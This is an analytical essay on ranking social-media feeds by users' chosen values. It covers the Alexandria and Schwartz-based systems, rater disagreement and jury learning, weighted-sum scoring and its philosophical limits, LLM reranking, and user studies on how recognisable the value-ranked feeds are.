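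A problem specific to feeds is that a personalised model can improve the correlation without changing the order of posts. If a user sees one point more humility in every post than other people do, a model that learns this habit will add 1 to every humility label. The correlation improves because humility moves up relative to the other values in each post. But if humility has a weight of w and the habit adds c points, every post's score changes by w × c, so the order stays the same.

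Personal labels can therefore improve a feed only where a user reads some posts differently from others. For example, a user might see equality in posts about disability but not in posts about taxes. Epstein and colleagues don't separate this from general habits, so we can't tell from their results how much a personalised feed would differ from one based on consensus labels. They found that personalisation helped men and Republicans more than other raters.

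### Separating slips from readings

Researchers traditionally treat disagreement among raters as error. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses "noise" only for disagreement that comes from inattention, unclear instructions or mistakes. Averaging works well against noise because raters are unlikely to all make the same mistake. The ratings by Epstein and colleagues show some of this benefit, since one person's ratings had a correlation of 0.260 with the consensus and 0.201 with another individual's ratings.

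But averaging also hides real differences. Suppose half the raters give the invented post on university admissions a 6 for equality because it demands the same rules for everyone, and the other half give it a 0 because it opposes help for disadvantaged groups. The consensus label is 3, which no rater gave. A bland post that everyone rates 4 will then rank above the admissions post for all users. That puts the admissions post too low for people who gave it a 6 and too high for those who gave it a 0.

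Researchers can estimate how much disagreement is error by asking people the same question twice. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) used such repeats to estimate how often raters depart from their usual answer. For a yes-or-no label, if each answer departs from the usual one with probability p, a person's two answers will differ with probability 2p(1 − p). If 18 per cent of these pairs of answers differ, p is 0.1.

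This makes it possible to correct the disagreement between people. If two people give different answers on 40 per cent of posts, and d is the share on which their usual answers differ, then

0.40 = 0.82d + 0.18(1 − d),

so d is about 34 per cent. In this invented case, most of the disagreement is real.

Gordon and colleagues applied the correction to a popular test for toxic-comment classifiers. The usual score is the probability that a classifier rates a toxic comment as more toxic than a harmless one, and good classifiers had reached 0.95. After the correction, even a classifier that always gave the majority's answer would score only 0.73, because so many people sincerely disagree with the majority.

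Epstein and colleagues didn't ask anyone to rate a post twice, so nobody can make this correction for equality or humility. The low correlations for those two values could come from deep differences in how people read the posts, many careless answers, or both. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two collections of judgements about chatbot answers, in which error alone explained fewer than a quarter of the disagreements. The share may well be similar for judgements about values, but that is a guess.

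Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a fuller way to decide whether to average people's labels or personalise them. They attribute disagreement to the difficulty of the item, the rater's general habits, the rater's reading of that particular item, and momentary slips. Raters later judge one another's answers, and a statistical model estimates how much of the variation comes from items, from people, and from pairs of people who regularly accept each other's reasoning. A shared label is reasonable if most of the variation comes from items. If most of it comes from people and pairs, there are several consistent readings, and averaging would obscure them.

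Chew and colleagues tried this on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. A study of equality would need the same people to rate the same posts twice, some weeks apart, and to review each other's answers. Even then, a changed answer may not be a mistake. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label them, then do it again months later. The expert put the boundaries in much the same places but labelled the segments differently, and the changes followed a pattern. This is only one reader, but it suggests that a person's reading of a text can change, in which case answers to a one-time questionnaire would go out of date.

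### Should labels be personal?

Perspectivism is the view that differences between raters can be meaningful in themselves, so researchers should preserve them. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) proposed the term "human label variation" to cover real disagreement, subjectivity and cases where several answers are plausible. In a feed, this view leads naturally to personal labels, which predict how strongly a given user would say a post expresses a value. These labels are separate from the value weights the user sets.

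For the admissions post, a personal label could be 6 for one user and 0 for another. If both uprank equality in their own feeds, each gets the order they expect without having to accept the other's idea of equality, which is a clear advantage over the consensus label of 3.

Predictions of how each user would judge a post may be least accurate for the users who need them most. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 methods of predicting individual ratings on 46 sets of English texts, including tasks such as judging politeness and hate speech. Predictions were worse for people who disagreed more with others. For each standard deviation of extra disagreement, the mean squared error rose by about 2.5 per cent of the squared range of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 6, that would be about 0.9 (0.025 × 36).

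Consensus labels already suit people with common views fairly well, so personalisation matters most to people with unusual ones. Lowmanstone and colleagues also found no sign that predictions were better for people who had supplied more ratings, so a longer questionnaire might not help. However, careless raters also disagree with others, and nobody can predict random answers. The study doesn't separate careless raters from people with consistent but unpopular opinions. It also didn't test the method of Epstein and colleagues.

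*Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) reports a related weakness with Schwartz's values. One argument in the data favours a multi-party political system because it would bring in fresh ideas. One rater linked this to universalism, the group of values that includes equality, while another linked it to achievement and personal security. The researchers wanted software to recognise such disputed arguments. Predicting each rater's labels separately and looking for differences gave F1 scores between 0.25 and 0.36, worse than the 0.51 for random guessing. Models trained directly to flag disputes scored between 0.65 and 0.80. The second approach had a slight advantage, because the researchers could add paraphrased examples to balance its training data but could not do this for the first.

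A feed could use this result without predicting anyone's opinion. It could rely on consensus labels for most posts, flag those whose equality label is likely to be disputed, and ask the user about a few of them. If the answers show that the user takes equality to mean equal treatment, the software could switch to that definition. The user can read and change a definition, unlike a model made of 500 decision trees.

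Personal labels also reproduce users' misreadings. If a user tends to take sarcasm literally, an accurate prediction of their ratings will include that mistake. Personal labels are easier to defend for humour, because whether a joke is funny depends on the reader. But predicting what a user finds funny is close to predicting what they will like, which engagement ranking already does.

### When a label has to be shared

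Some decisions apply to everyone at once. Gordon and colleagues give the examples of a platform deciding whether to remove a comment, stop a video from earning advertising money or mark a post as disinformation. The same is true when a platform downranks attacks on equality in all its feeds, or when a researcher measures whether X shows more posts about equality than it did last year. If "equality" meant something different for each user, nobody outside the platform could check a claim that such posts had increased.

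Taking the raters' consensus produces a shared label, but it lets whoever happened to be in the sample decide. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposes choosing these people openly. Its software learns to predict each rater's judgements from their past labels and other information. The designer then specifies a jury, for example six men and six women with equal numbers from four ethnic groups. The software repeatedly draws juries that fit this description, predicts how each juror would judge the post, averages the predictions within each jury, and takes the median of those averages.

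Suppose some jurors would rate the admissions post 5 for equality and others would rate it 1. A jury with six of each gives an average of 3, while a jury with nine who would say 5 and three who would say 1 gives an average of (9 × 5 + 3 × 1) / 12 = 4. The post's rank therefore depends on who sits on the jury. Any consensus label depends on who the raters are, but here the designer has to state how they were chosen.

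Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries for judging toxic comments. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as juries drawn from the original data would have had, and using them changed 14 per cent of the classifications. The choice of raters can therefore affect results in practice, at least for toxicity.

Choosing a jury is harder for equality than for harassment. With harassment, there is a good case for giving extra seats to the groups that suffer most of it. But disputes about equality are partly about which groups are at a disadvantage, so a jury chosen this way would assume an answer to the question it has to decide. A jury that matches the population avoids this problem, but it can outvote a minority on posts about that minority. A platform could at least publish the jury's make-up and the spread of its ratings, so that a unanimous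 3 looks different from a 3 that averages 6 and 0.

Jury learning also depends on predicting how individuals would vote, including the dissenters whose views it is meant to protect. If the pattern Lowmanstone and colleagues found holds here, the dissenters' votes are the ones the software is most likely to get wrong. For a label that affects everyone, a platform should regularly check the predicted votes against real people's votes, especially on posts that divide the jury.

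## Combining several values into one score

Both systems sort posts by the weighted sum of their value labels, which Kolluri and colleagues write as

s_i = Σ r_iv × w_v,

where s_i is the score of post i, r_iv is its label for value v, and w_v is the user's weight for that value.

Suppose a user gives freedom and equality a weight of 0.5 each and humour a weight of 1. Three invented posts, labelled from 0 to 2, then score as follows:

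| Post | Freedom (0.5) | Equality (0.5) | Humour (1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: earnest post on civil rights | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B: plain joke | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| C: satire on censorship | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2.5 |

Post C leads because it is as funny as B and also weakly supports freedom. If the model fails to detect the satire and labels C zero on every value, C drops from first place to last. An error in a label changes the score by the size of the error times that value's weight, so for this user an error about humor changes the score twice as much as an equally large error about freedom.

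Posts A and B tie, so the Schwartz-based system would keep them in X's order. Ties are common. If a user activates only one value, its seven labels produce only seven different scores, and most posts score 0. X's engagement ranking then determines the order of most of the feed.

### Counting the same thing twice

Now the user adds tolerance with a weight of 0.5, and the model gives post A a label of 2 for it. A's score rises to 3, which puts it ahead of the satire. If the model based its equality and tolerance labels on the same sentence about equal treatment, adding tolerance had the same effect on A as doubling the weight of equality.

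Alexandria merges values whose labels correlate at 0.6 or more, but pairs just below that limit still overlap. If two labels vary by the same amount and have a correlation of r, each extra point of equality comes with r extra points of tolerance on average. The effective weight of equality is therefore

w_equality + r × w_tolerance.

With a correlation of 0.59 and weights of 0.5, that is about 0.8 instead of the 0.5 the user chose.

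The effect grows with the size of the library. Alexandria has separate entries for knowledge, knowledgeable people, wisdom and usefulness. If someone gives all four a weight of 1, an informative post can gain up to 8 points from them, while "Adding humor" can add at most 2. In the experiment by Kolluri and colleagues, knowledge, usefulness and wisdom were each upranked by more than half of the people with the full library. Many of them probably gave informative posts more weight than they realised.

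Adding labels together can be reasonable. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues intend a post that expresses several wanted values to rank higher, and a post that defends both equal pay and religious minorities arguably deserves credit for each. But the formula also counts a single quality twice when two labels describe it. A designer could group related values and count only the highest label in each group. Equality and tolerance would then together add 1 point to post A, and its score would stay at 2.

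### What a weighted sum assumes

Post D, a light-hearted account of a village vote, makes the formula's assumptions easier to see. The model gives it 1 for freedom, 1 for equality and 1 for humour. Its combined score is 2, the same as A and B.

This tie depends on the labels being evenly spaced. Alexandria's prompt describes 1 as weak and 2 as strong, but those words don't imply that strong support is worth exactly twice as much as weak support. If strong support is worth three times as much, A and B score 3 and D falls behind them. If it is worth one and a half times as much, they score 1.5 and D overtakes them.

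A weighted sum also fixes the rate at which one value can make up for another. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues give the example of a user who sets tradition to 1 and personal security to 0.25, so a post about personal security needs a label four times as high to rank equally with one about tradition. Their labels stop at 6, so personal security can add at most 1.5 points, and a post that expresses only that value can never match one labelled 2 for tradition. The rate also stays the same regardless of what the user has already seen, so the twentieth joke in a row gets as many points as the first.

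No weights can put D ahead of both A and B. D's labels are exactly halfway between theirs, so its score is always the average of their scores. A user who likes posts that mix a little politics with a little humour therefore can't use the sliders to rank D above both the earnest post and the plain joke.

Finally, the formula assumes that no value changes how much another is worth. A pun about cheese and a joke about a massacre can both score 2 for humour and gain the same number of points, although most people who uprank humour want only the pun. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that linear weights can't capture preferences for particular combinations of values. They chose linear weights because platforms commonly use them and because they are easy to interpret, since anyone can see how many points each value added to a post.

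### Do freedom and humour share a scale?

Some philosophers would object to combining values into one score at all, as Alexandria's formula does. At the end of *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin argues that people have many goals, that these goals conflict, and that not all of them share a common measure. He says that grading every value on one scale would turn moral decisions into something "which a slide rule could, in principle, perform".

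Yet Berlin also writes that liberty must be weighed against equality, justice and security, and that people often have to compromise, but he rejects the belief that a calculation can find the correct compromise. A user can set the sliders without believing that, and may just be indicating what they would like to see today.

The small-improvement argument makes the objection more precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with Joseph Raz's choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. So neither career is better than the other, and they aren't equally good.

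The example posts allow the same test. A, the civil-rights post, ties with B, the joke, and C is much like B with a little support for freedom added, so the formula must rank C above A. But a reader who can't choose between A and B may find it just as hard to choose between A and C, the slightly more political joke. In that case A and B were never equal, and giving both a score of 2 was misleading.

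In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang describes such options as "on a par", meaning that they can be compared, but neither is better and they aren't equally good. She wants machines to recognise these cases and involve people. She thinks nothing about the options themselves could ever justify settling such a choice by flipping a coin. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports that Chang also criticised designers who assign weights to several goals and adjust them until the results look acceptable, because this assumes that one option must always be better or the two equal.

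Other philosophers explain the same cases without introducing a new relation. Some hold that one option is better but we don't know which. Others think "better" is vague, like "bald", so borderline cases have no definite answer. The vagueness view is the easiest to reconcile with a weighted sum. Chang herself accepts that people may make a vague concept more precise in an arbitrary way, and setting a slider would be one way to do so.

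Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, agrees with Chang that a weighted score can't represent such cases, but points out that incommensurability is a relation between options rather than between goals. Choosing between a great speech on freedom and a feeble pun can be easy, even though freedom and humour may be very different. Wang adds that some hard choices matter little. Someone torn between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona can just pick one.

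A feed has to put some post first, but the order doesn't have to express a judgement that the first post is better. The software could remove only the posts that another post clearly beats, an approach known as Pareto optimisation. Post C beats B because its labels are at least as high for every value and higher for freedom. None of A, C and D beats another in this way, so the feed could rotate them.

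Ranking one post above another only when it matches or exceeds the other on every value works for three values but not for 78, because hardly any post would meet that condition. The rule also leaves easy choices undecided. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. The rule can't rank preventing the Holocaust higher, because the other option is better in one respect, which is that it includes cake.

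The philosophical objection matters little in practice for a single user's feed, because the user can read both posts within a minute and change the weights afterwards. It matters more if a platform sets one exchange rate between freedom and equality for millions of people. Wang describes how Bertsimas and colleagues handled a similar problem in allocating donated livers. They simulated hundreds of rules, recorded how each affected deaths, regional fairness and transport distance, discarded any that were clearly worse than another, and left policymakers to choose among the rest. A platform could likewise publish the feeds that several sets of weights produce, so that whoever chooses the weights can see what would be lost under each set.

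### Other ways to combine values

Designers can keep the same labels and replace the weighted sum with another rule. The table shows how the order of the four posts changes:

| Rule | Resulting order |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | C, then A, B and D tied |
| Strict priority: humour, then equality, then freedom | C, B, D, A |
| Minimum of 1 for equality, then weighted sum | A and D tied, then C, B |
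| Humour and either freedom or equality | C and D tied, then A and B tied |
| Quota: every second post must be serious, while any remain | C, A, then B and D tied |

Strict priority compares posts on the most important value and uses the next one only to break ties. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues considered and rejected this method, following Schwartz's view that trade-offs among all of a person's values represent that person better than the top few values alone. Strict priority is also fragile, because a one-point error in scoring the top value outweighs all the other values.

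A weighted sum can imitate strict priority if the weights are far enough apart. In Alexandria, weights of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 do this for three values, but no set of weights can do it for four because each weight must be between 0.1 and 1. The Schwartz-based system can't do it even for two values. One point of the top value would have to outweigh six points of the next, but the sliders move in steps of 0.25, so one positive weight can be at most four times another.

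Minimums and maximums are most useful as vetoes. Suppose a user upranks humour and downranks offensive content, both with full weight. A very funny and very offensive joke then scores 2 − 2 = 0, the same as a post that is neither, and it rises further if the model also labels it as "self-expression". A rule that hides every post labelled 2 for offensiveness prevents this. But a single wrong label can then remove a harmless post, and a minimum for a rare value may leave almost nothing to read.

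Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest letting users combine values with "and" and "or". The software could take the higher label for "or" and the lower one for "and", so the rule in the table becomes

min(humour, max(freedom, equality)).

This rule gives C and D a score of 1 and the other two posts 0. It is the only rule in the table that ranks D above both A and B. Users could also limit a value to certain subjects, for instance by asking for caring only in political posts. But writing a long rule is harder than moving a slider, and a user who leaves out an "or" by mistake could lose half their feed.

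Except for the quota, all of these rules score each post separately. If a feed contains 30 jokes that score 2.5 and 10 serious posts that score 2, jokes take all of the first 20 places, even though the user gave freedom and equality half the total weight. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, found that participants considered the balance of perspectives across the feed instead of evaluating posts in isolation.

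Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, steer a whole list towards a chosen mix of news categories. Their method multiplies the predicted probability that a reader will click on an article by

target share of its category / current share of its category.

If crime stories make up 60 per cent of a site's predicted clicks and the editors want 40 per cent, the system multiplies each crime story's probability by two-thirds. A setting from 0 to 1 controls how much this result is mixed with the original ranking.

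They tested it on data from the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet against CaliRec, an older method that builds each reader's list one article at a time to match the target. For an equal mix of categories, CaliRec reduced the average distance between a reader's top ten articles and the target from 4.87 to 0.03, where 0 is a perfect match. Neither version of the new method got below 2.5. The new method only slightly adjusts the probabilities and aims for the right mix across all readers, so one person's list can remain lopsided. For a user who wants half of their feed to be serious, building the list post by post seems better.

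Matching the mix of articles that the editors had made available slightly improved predictions of what readers would click, while aiming for an equal mix of categories generally made them worse. Values would be harder to handle than news categories because one item can express several values, whereas each article in this test belonged to only one category. A satire on censorship could fit quotas for both humour and freedom, and the designer would have to decide whether to count it towards both.

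### Describing the feed in words

A language model can also rank items directly from written instructions. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) gave three models summaries of the last ten videos a person had watched and of 30 videos YouTube recommended next. In one prompt, they asked only for a ranking that suited the person. In the other, they also asked the model to broaden the range of topics and political views and to move conspiratorial or extreme videos down.

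The table shows the probability that a conspiratorial or extreme video ranked above another video for people who had been watching right-leaning content. The probability was 0.48 in YouTube's own order.

| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalisation only | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| With the added instructions | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

The added instructions worked on all three models. They made the rankings less relevant to the person's viewing than personalisation alone did, but still at least as relevant as YouTube's order. They were also meant to widen the range of political views near the top, but that range was no wider than on YouTube.

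Instructions can express things that a sum of labels can't, such as "jokes are fine, but not about the war". But the same words had much stronger effects on GPT-5.6 Sol than on GPT-4o-mini, the model that Alexandria uses for its labels. A user of a weighted sum knows that, for example, one point of humour is worth two of freedom, while the trade-off under a prompt depends on the model and may change with a new one. A reasonable compromise would be to have a model turn the user's instructions into weights and vetoes that the user can check.

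### Adding engagement back in

A platform that depends on advertising is unlikely to drop engagement altogether. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues note that it could enter the formula as one more term:

score = Σ (label × value weight) + engagement weight × predicted engagement.

Suppose the platform rescales predicted engagement to run from 0 to 2, and post A gets 0.4, B gets 1.8 and C gets 0.6. The satire stays ahead of the plain joke until the engagement weight reaches about 0.42, after which the joke leads. The rescaling is essential because if predicted engagement ran from 0 to 50, even a small weight would let engagement override the values.

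*Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) examines how much weight a recommender should give to behaviours such as clicks and shares. It shows that users benefit when the weights favour behaviours that better reflect what people value and that the platform can predict with less error. The researchers then chose weights for Facebook using data on about 70 million shared links. Accounting for prediction error gave users more value, and the chosen weights also reduced misinformation, though they weren't chosen for that purpose.

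Their results concern behaviour, but their point about error plausibly applies to value labels too. If the model labels humility badly, a high weight for humility mostly adds noise to the ranking. A designer could reduce the weight automatically, but then the slider would no longer set the weight the user thinks it does. Telling users which labels are unreliable would avoid this mismatch.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues left the engagement term out because X's own selection had already taken engagement into account.

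### Posts that never reach the ranker

Since neither system can add posts to the inventory, a small inventory may contain nothing that the user asked for. If 2 per cent of the posts on X's "For You" feed express a value, and these posts appear independently, the chance that Alexandria's 70 or so posts include none of them is 0.98^70, or about 24 per cent. With the 270 or so posts that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues collected for each ranking in their first experiment, the chance falls below 1 per cent, but the user would still find only five or six such posts. In that experiment, they tested only values expressed in at least one post in the participant's inventory.

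The pool of candidates for reranking can be narrow. In the YouTube data, the 30 recommendations included the video that the person watched next in only 1.1 per cent of viewing sessions. Ghasemian and colleagues worked with recommendations reconstructed by replaying people's viewing histories through automated accounts, so the real lists may have matched better. Still, a reranker limited to those 30 videos could almost never have put the person's next choice first.

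A platform could avoid this by using values earlier, when it gathers candidate posts. Facebook, for example, could add value labels to the lightweight model that makes its first cut. A post about equality from a stranger could then reach the final ranking even if few people were likely to click on it. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues expect this to change what users see more than late reranking does. They recommend that platforms compare the effects of adding values at different stages on well-being and attitudes as well as on engagement.

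A platform could reduce the computation needed to label so many posts by labelling each one once, when it appears, and reusing the labels for every user. This would be easier for the Schwartz-based system than for Alexandria, whose labels depend on which values a user has activated. Labels personalized to each user would need a separate prediction for every pair of user and post.

A larger inventory also makes labelling errors more visible. Some posts score highest because they express the chosen values most strongly, and others because their labels are too high by mistake. Software that picks 20 posts out of 70 has to include ordinary posts, but if it picks 20 out of 100,000, it can fill the whole feed with extreme scores, many of which may be errors. A platform that moves values to an earlier stage should therefore check the labels of the posts that reach the top, because accuracy could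 be much higher on a random sample.

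## How users set the weights and whether they recognise the result

In both systems, users set the weights with sliders. The Schwartz-based system fits all 19 of its values on one screen. Alexandria has 78, so its users need help finding the ones they care about.

### Finding values in a long list

Alexandria first shows new users five values: a world at peace, education and entertainment, knowledge, appreciation, and collectivism. Users can uprank, downrank or skip each one. To pick these five, Kolluri and colleagues turned the name and definition of every value into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. They grouped the embeddings into clusters and took the value closest to the centre of each, so that the first screen would cover a wide range of ideas.

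The extension then recommends ten more values. It averages the user's choices into a single list of numbers,

p = (1/n) × Σ (w_v × e_v),

where e_v is the embedding of value v, w_v is 1 if the user upranked it and -1 if they downranked it, and n is the number of values they chose. The ten recommended values are those with embeddings most similar to p. Someone who upranks peace and downranks collectivism, for example, gets values with descriptions that resemble peace more than collectivism. They can then open the full list and adjust the strength of each choice.

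The recommendations resemble what the user already likes, so they are more useful for finding values to uprank than values to downrank. Someone who wants less spam will probably have to look for it in the list.

The first screen seems to strongly influence which values people use. In the experiment by Kolluri and colleagues, all five values on that screen were among the eight that people used most. Collectivism came third, with 77 per cent of people giving it a weight, and it seems unlikely that so many would have looked for it unprompted. The researchers accept that the opening choices may have affected what people explored. Showing each new user five randomly chosen values would make it possible to measure this effect.

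### What people did with 78 values

Kolluri and colleagues first held interviews in which 12 people used the extension on their own feeds. Each person tried a single framework, without knowing that a larger library existed, and then tried the library. Ten preferred the library. One said that some of the additional values seemed more concrete. Another saw a lot of politics in their first ranking with the library, so they looked for the values responsible, changed them and noticed a big difference.

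However, everyone used the library second, when they had more practice and may have guessed which version the researchers hoped they would like.

In the larger experiment, Kolluri and colleagues randomly assigned 44 people to the full library and 213 to one of the six frameworks. After the first reranking, everyone had ten minutes to adjust their values and look at the results. They reranked their feeds about seven times on average.

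| Value | Upranked (full library) | Downranked (full library) | Mean weight (one framework) | Mean weight (full library) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 50.0% | 4.5% | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Equality | 36.4% | 29.5% | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Freedom | 27.3% | 15.9% | 0.57 | 0.13 |

Hardly anyone wanted less humour, but people were divided over equality. People can downrank a value without opposing it. More people downranked "a world at peace" (40.9 per cent) than upranked it (38.6 per cent), but few of those who downranked it can have opposed peace. They may have understood the value as a topic and wanted fewer posts about war.

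Of the 44 people, 14 (31.8 per cent) gave a weight to even the least popular value in the library, "committing". Kolluri and colleagues take this as a sign that people need a large library. But the same 14 people could have moved every slider, and every value would then have reached 31.8 per cent even if nobody else wanted it. To match the reported average of 49 per cent, the other 30 would have used about a quarter of the values each, which would also fit the wide spread around that average.

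The answers people gave afterwards are better evidence for a large library. Kolluri and colleagues asked people which values they had wanted but couldn't find, and people with a single framework named something missing in 84 answers. Two researchers checked whether the full library had a match for each, and both found one for 55. They agreed only moderately (0.49, where 1 is perfect), but 55 is a cautious count because it includes only matches they both accepted.

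### Why equality's weight fell

Kolluri and colleagues suggest that people replaced equality with more precise values, but they may also simply not have got round to every value. Ten minutes for 78 values is under eight seconds each. Suppose that people who still used a value gave it the same average weight as people with one framework did. The mean weight in the full library would then be the mean in the single framework multiplied by the share of people who used the value:

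- Humour: 0.72 × 0.545 = 0.39. The actual mean was 0.45.
- Freedom: 0.57 × 0.432 = 0.25. The actual mean was 0.13.
- Equality: 0.50 × 0.659 = 0.33. The actual mean was 0.07.

These predictions are minimums, because some people with one framework probably skipped the value too, so the average weight among people who did use it would be higher. Lack of attention could therefore explain the fall for humour, and the gap it leaves for freedom is within the margin of error. It doesn't fully explain the result for equality, and neither does the replacement theory, because someone who prefers a more precise value has no reason to downrank equality.

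The two groups also started differently. People with the full library first went through opening screens that prompted them to uprank or downrank each recommendation, while people with a single framework went straight to the list. If equality was often among the ten recommendations, some people may have downranked it just because of the prompt.

The groups were also small, so a few people could have made a large difference. If five of the 44 had upranked equality at full strength instead of downranking it, the mean would have been about 0.30. Based on the published figures, the true fall could be anywhere between roughly 0.06 and 0.80.

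Equality was one of 18 values whose weights differed significantly between the groups, out of 78 comparisons. About four would normally pass the 5 per cent threshold by chance, so finding 18 suggests that people used the full library differently. However, the comparisons aren't independent, because the same 44 people appear in all of them.

It is less clear which values changed. Kolluri and colleagues corrected for running many tests, using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, when they checked which average weights differed from zero, but they report no such correction for the comparison between groups. With 78 tests, the procedure requires the smallest p-value to be below about 0.0006, or the two smallest to be below about 0.0013, and so on. Judging by the published test statistics, none of the 18 differences would pass. Equality's p-value was 0.02, so its fall could be due to chance.

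Kolluri and colleagues could test their explanation more directly by checking whether the people who ignored equality also upranked tolerance or compassion, which group averages can't show.

### Holding a value and wanting to see it

The Schwartz-based system has a slider for each value, with a definition beside it. The feed changes as the user moves the sliders. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also tried using people's answers to Schwartz's questionnaire to choose what to uprank.

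A questionnaire saves people from predicting how a slider will change their feed, but it works only if people want their feed to reflect the values they hold. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues checked this with 47 people who had filled in the questionnaire and could move all 19 sliders. The correlation between a person's questionnaire scores and their slider weights averaged 0.39 and was positive for 94 per cent of participants.

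People therefore tend to ask for values they hold, but a correlation of 0.39 accounts for only about 15 per cent of the variation in the weights. The correlation may be lower in ordinary use, because everyone in the study answered the questionnaire just before setting the sliders, which could have reminded them of their values or made them want to be consistent.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also asked 13 other people, recruited through university mailing lists, to think aloud while using the sliders. One participant cared about nature, so a questionnaire about their values would have given it a high weight. They downranked it instead, because they expected people on Twitter to amplify the worst part of any discussion about it. They would have liked such posts on a platform where people understood the subject.

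Other users began with a topic and looked for a value to match it. One upranked responsibility and equality to get research on fairness in computer science. Another upranked achievement to get posts about AI and was pleased to get a motivational speaker as well, but someone who wants only AI research would be better off with a topic filter. Others couldn't predict how some of the values would change their feed.

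### Telling two feeds apart

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether the weights had a visible effect by measuring recognisability, which is how often users can tell the feed ranked by their chosen values from another feed. In their first experiment, 141 people each saw two unlabelled feeds side by side. Each feed contained 20 posts from the person's own "For You" inventory, one in X's order and the other ranked by a single value. Participants then said which feed contained more content reflecting that value.

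Each person did this four times, with four values that they had scored highly in the questionnaire. They chose the value-ranked feed in 76.1 per cent of trials, when guessing would have given 50 per cent. The table shows some of the results by value:

| Value | Trials | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 4 | 100.0% |
| Lawfulness | 16 | 93.8% |
| Caring | 39 | 89.7% |
| Equality | 55 | 89.1% |
| Independent thoughts | 84 | 72.6% |
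| Pleasure | 39 | 69.2% |
| Novelty | 18 | 66.7% |
| Independent actions | 71 | 62.0% |
| Respect (interpersonal conformity) | 17 | 47.1% |

The result for power (which Schwartz calls dominance) is weak evidence because it is based on only four trials. All four answers were correct, but the true rate could still be as low as about 40 per cent. The result for equality is much firmer because it is based on 55 trials.

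Independent thoughts and independent actions, the values closest to freedom, were the two values people saw most often, but both were below average. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that such values are harder to understand than caring, and that X may already favour them, which would make the two feeds more alike. It is also easy to connect a post about racism or poverty with equality, while almost any post with an opinion could show independent thought.

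In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves. Depending on their group, they could move one slider, up to two, three, four or five, or all 19. They adjusted a feed until it suited them, then completed four comparisons with other posts, trying each time to pick out the feed that used their weights. Those who had changed one slider were right 72.6 per cent of the time, compared with 61.5 per cent for those who had changed more.

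Recognisability dropped between one slider and several. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found this drop in a further analysis that they call exploratory. In their planned analysis, they tested whether recognisability fell steadily with each additional slider and found no significant trend. But an earlier pilot with 150 people had shown the same drop, so it probably isn't due to chance.

They think the task becomes harder because people have to keep several values in mind. The feed also becomes less distinctive. Nearly all of the top 20 posts may express a single value, but five values have to share those 20 places, and some posts may reach the top 20 with moderate labels for several values and a strong label for none.

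Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also say that setting even one slider made the task harder than in the first experiment, partly because people could choose any weight from -1 to 1. But when only one value has a weight, the size of that weight doesn't affect the order. Weights of 0.25 and 1 produce the same ranking, because multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change which scores are higher.

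Downranking affects whether users can recognise the result. If 5 per cent of posts express a value, downranking it removes about one post from the top 20 and leaves the rest in X's order. The system has done what the user asked, but the reranked feed is almost identical to X's original, so nobody could be expected to recognise the result.

### What a correct answer means

Someone who can't tell the feeds apart will still guess right half the time. If k is the share of trials in which people really recognise the feed, and they guess in the rest, then

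share correct = k + (1 − k)/2,

so k is twice the share correct, minus 1.

| Weights | Other feed | Correct | Recognised without guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value from the questionnaire | X's order | 76.1% | 52% |
| One slider changed | X's order | 72.6% | 45% |
| More than one slider changed | X's order | 61.5% | 23% |
| Up to one slider | Random order | 71.1% | 42% |
| Up to 19 sliders | Random order | 69.4% | 39% |

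This is a simplification, since people can be partly sure. But it shows that people recognised their own feed in only about a quarter of trials when they had changed more than one slider.

The two results with a random order come from a check with 69 more people, which rules out the possibility that people just picked the less familiar feed without noticing any values. They could have done this in the main experiments because they know what their usual X feed looks like. A randomly shuffled feed should look unfamiliar too, but the 69 people still chose correctly about 70 per cent of the time.

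People with all 19 sliders did better when the comparison was a shuffled feed (69.4 per cent) than similar people had done when it was X's order (61.0 per cent). Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that X's order may already reflect users' values a little. With so few people, the difference could also be due to chance.

These results are good evidence that the labels and weights have some visible effect on the feed, but they do not show that the feed closely matches the user's weights. For instance, a feed ranked by tolerance might contain more serious posts than a feed in X's order or a random order, and people could choose it for that reason. A stricter test would compare a person's feed with one ranked by somebody else's weights, because both would contain many posts that express values and would differ only in which values.

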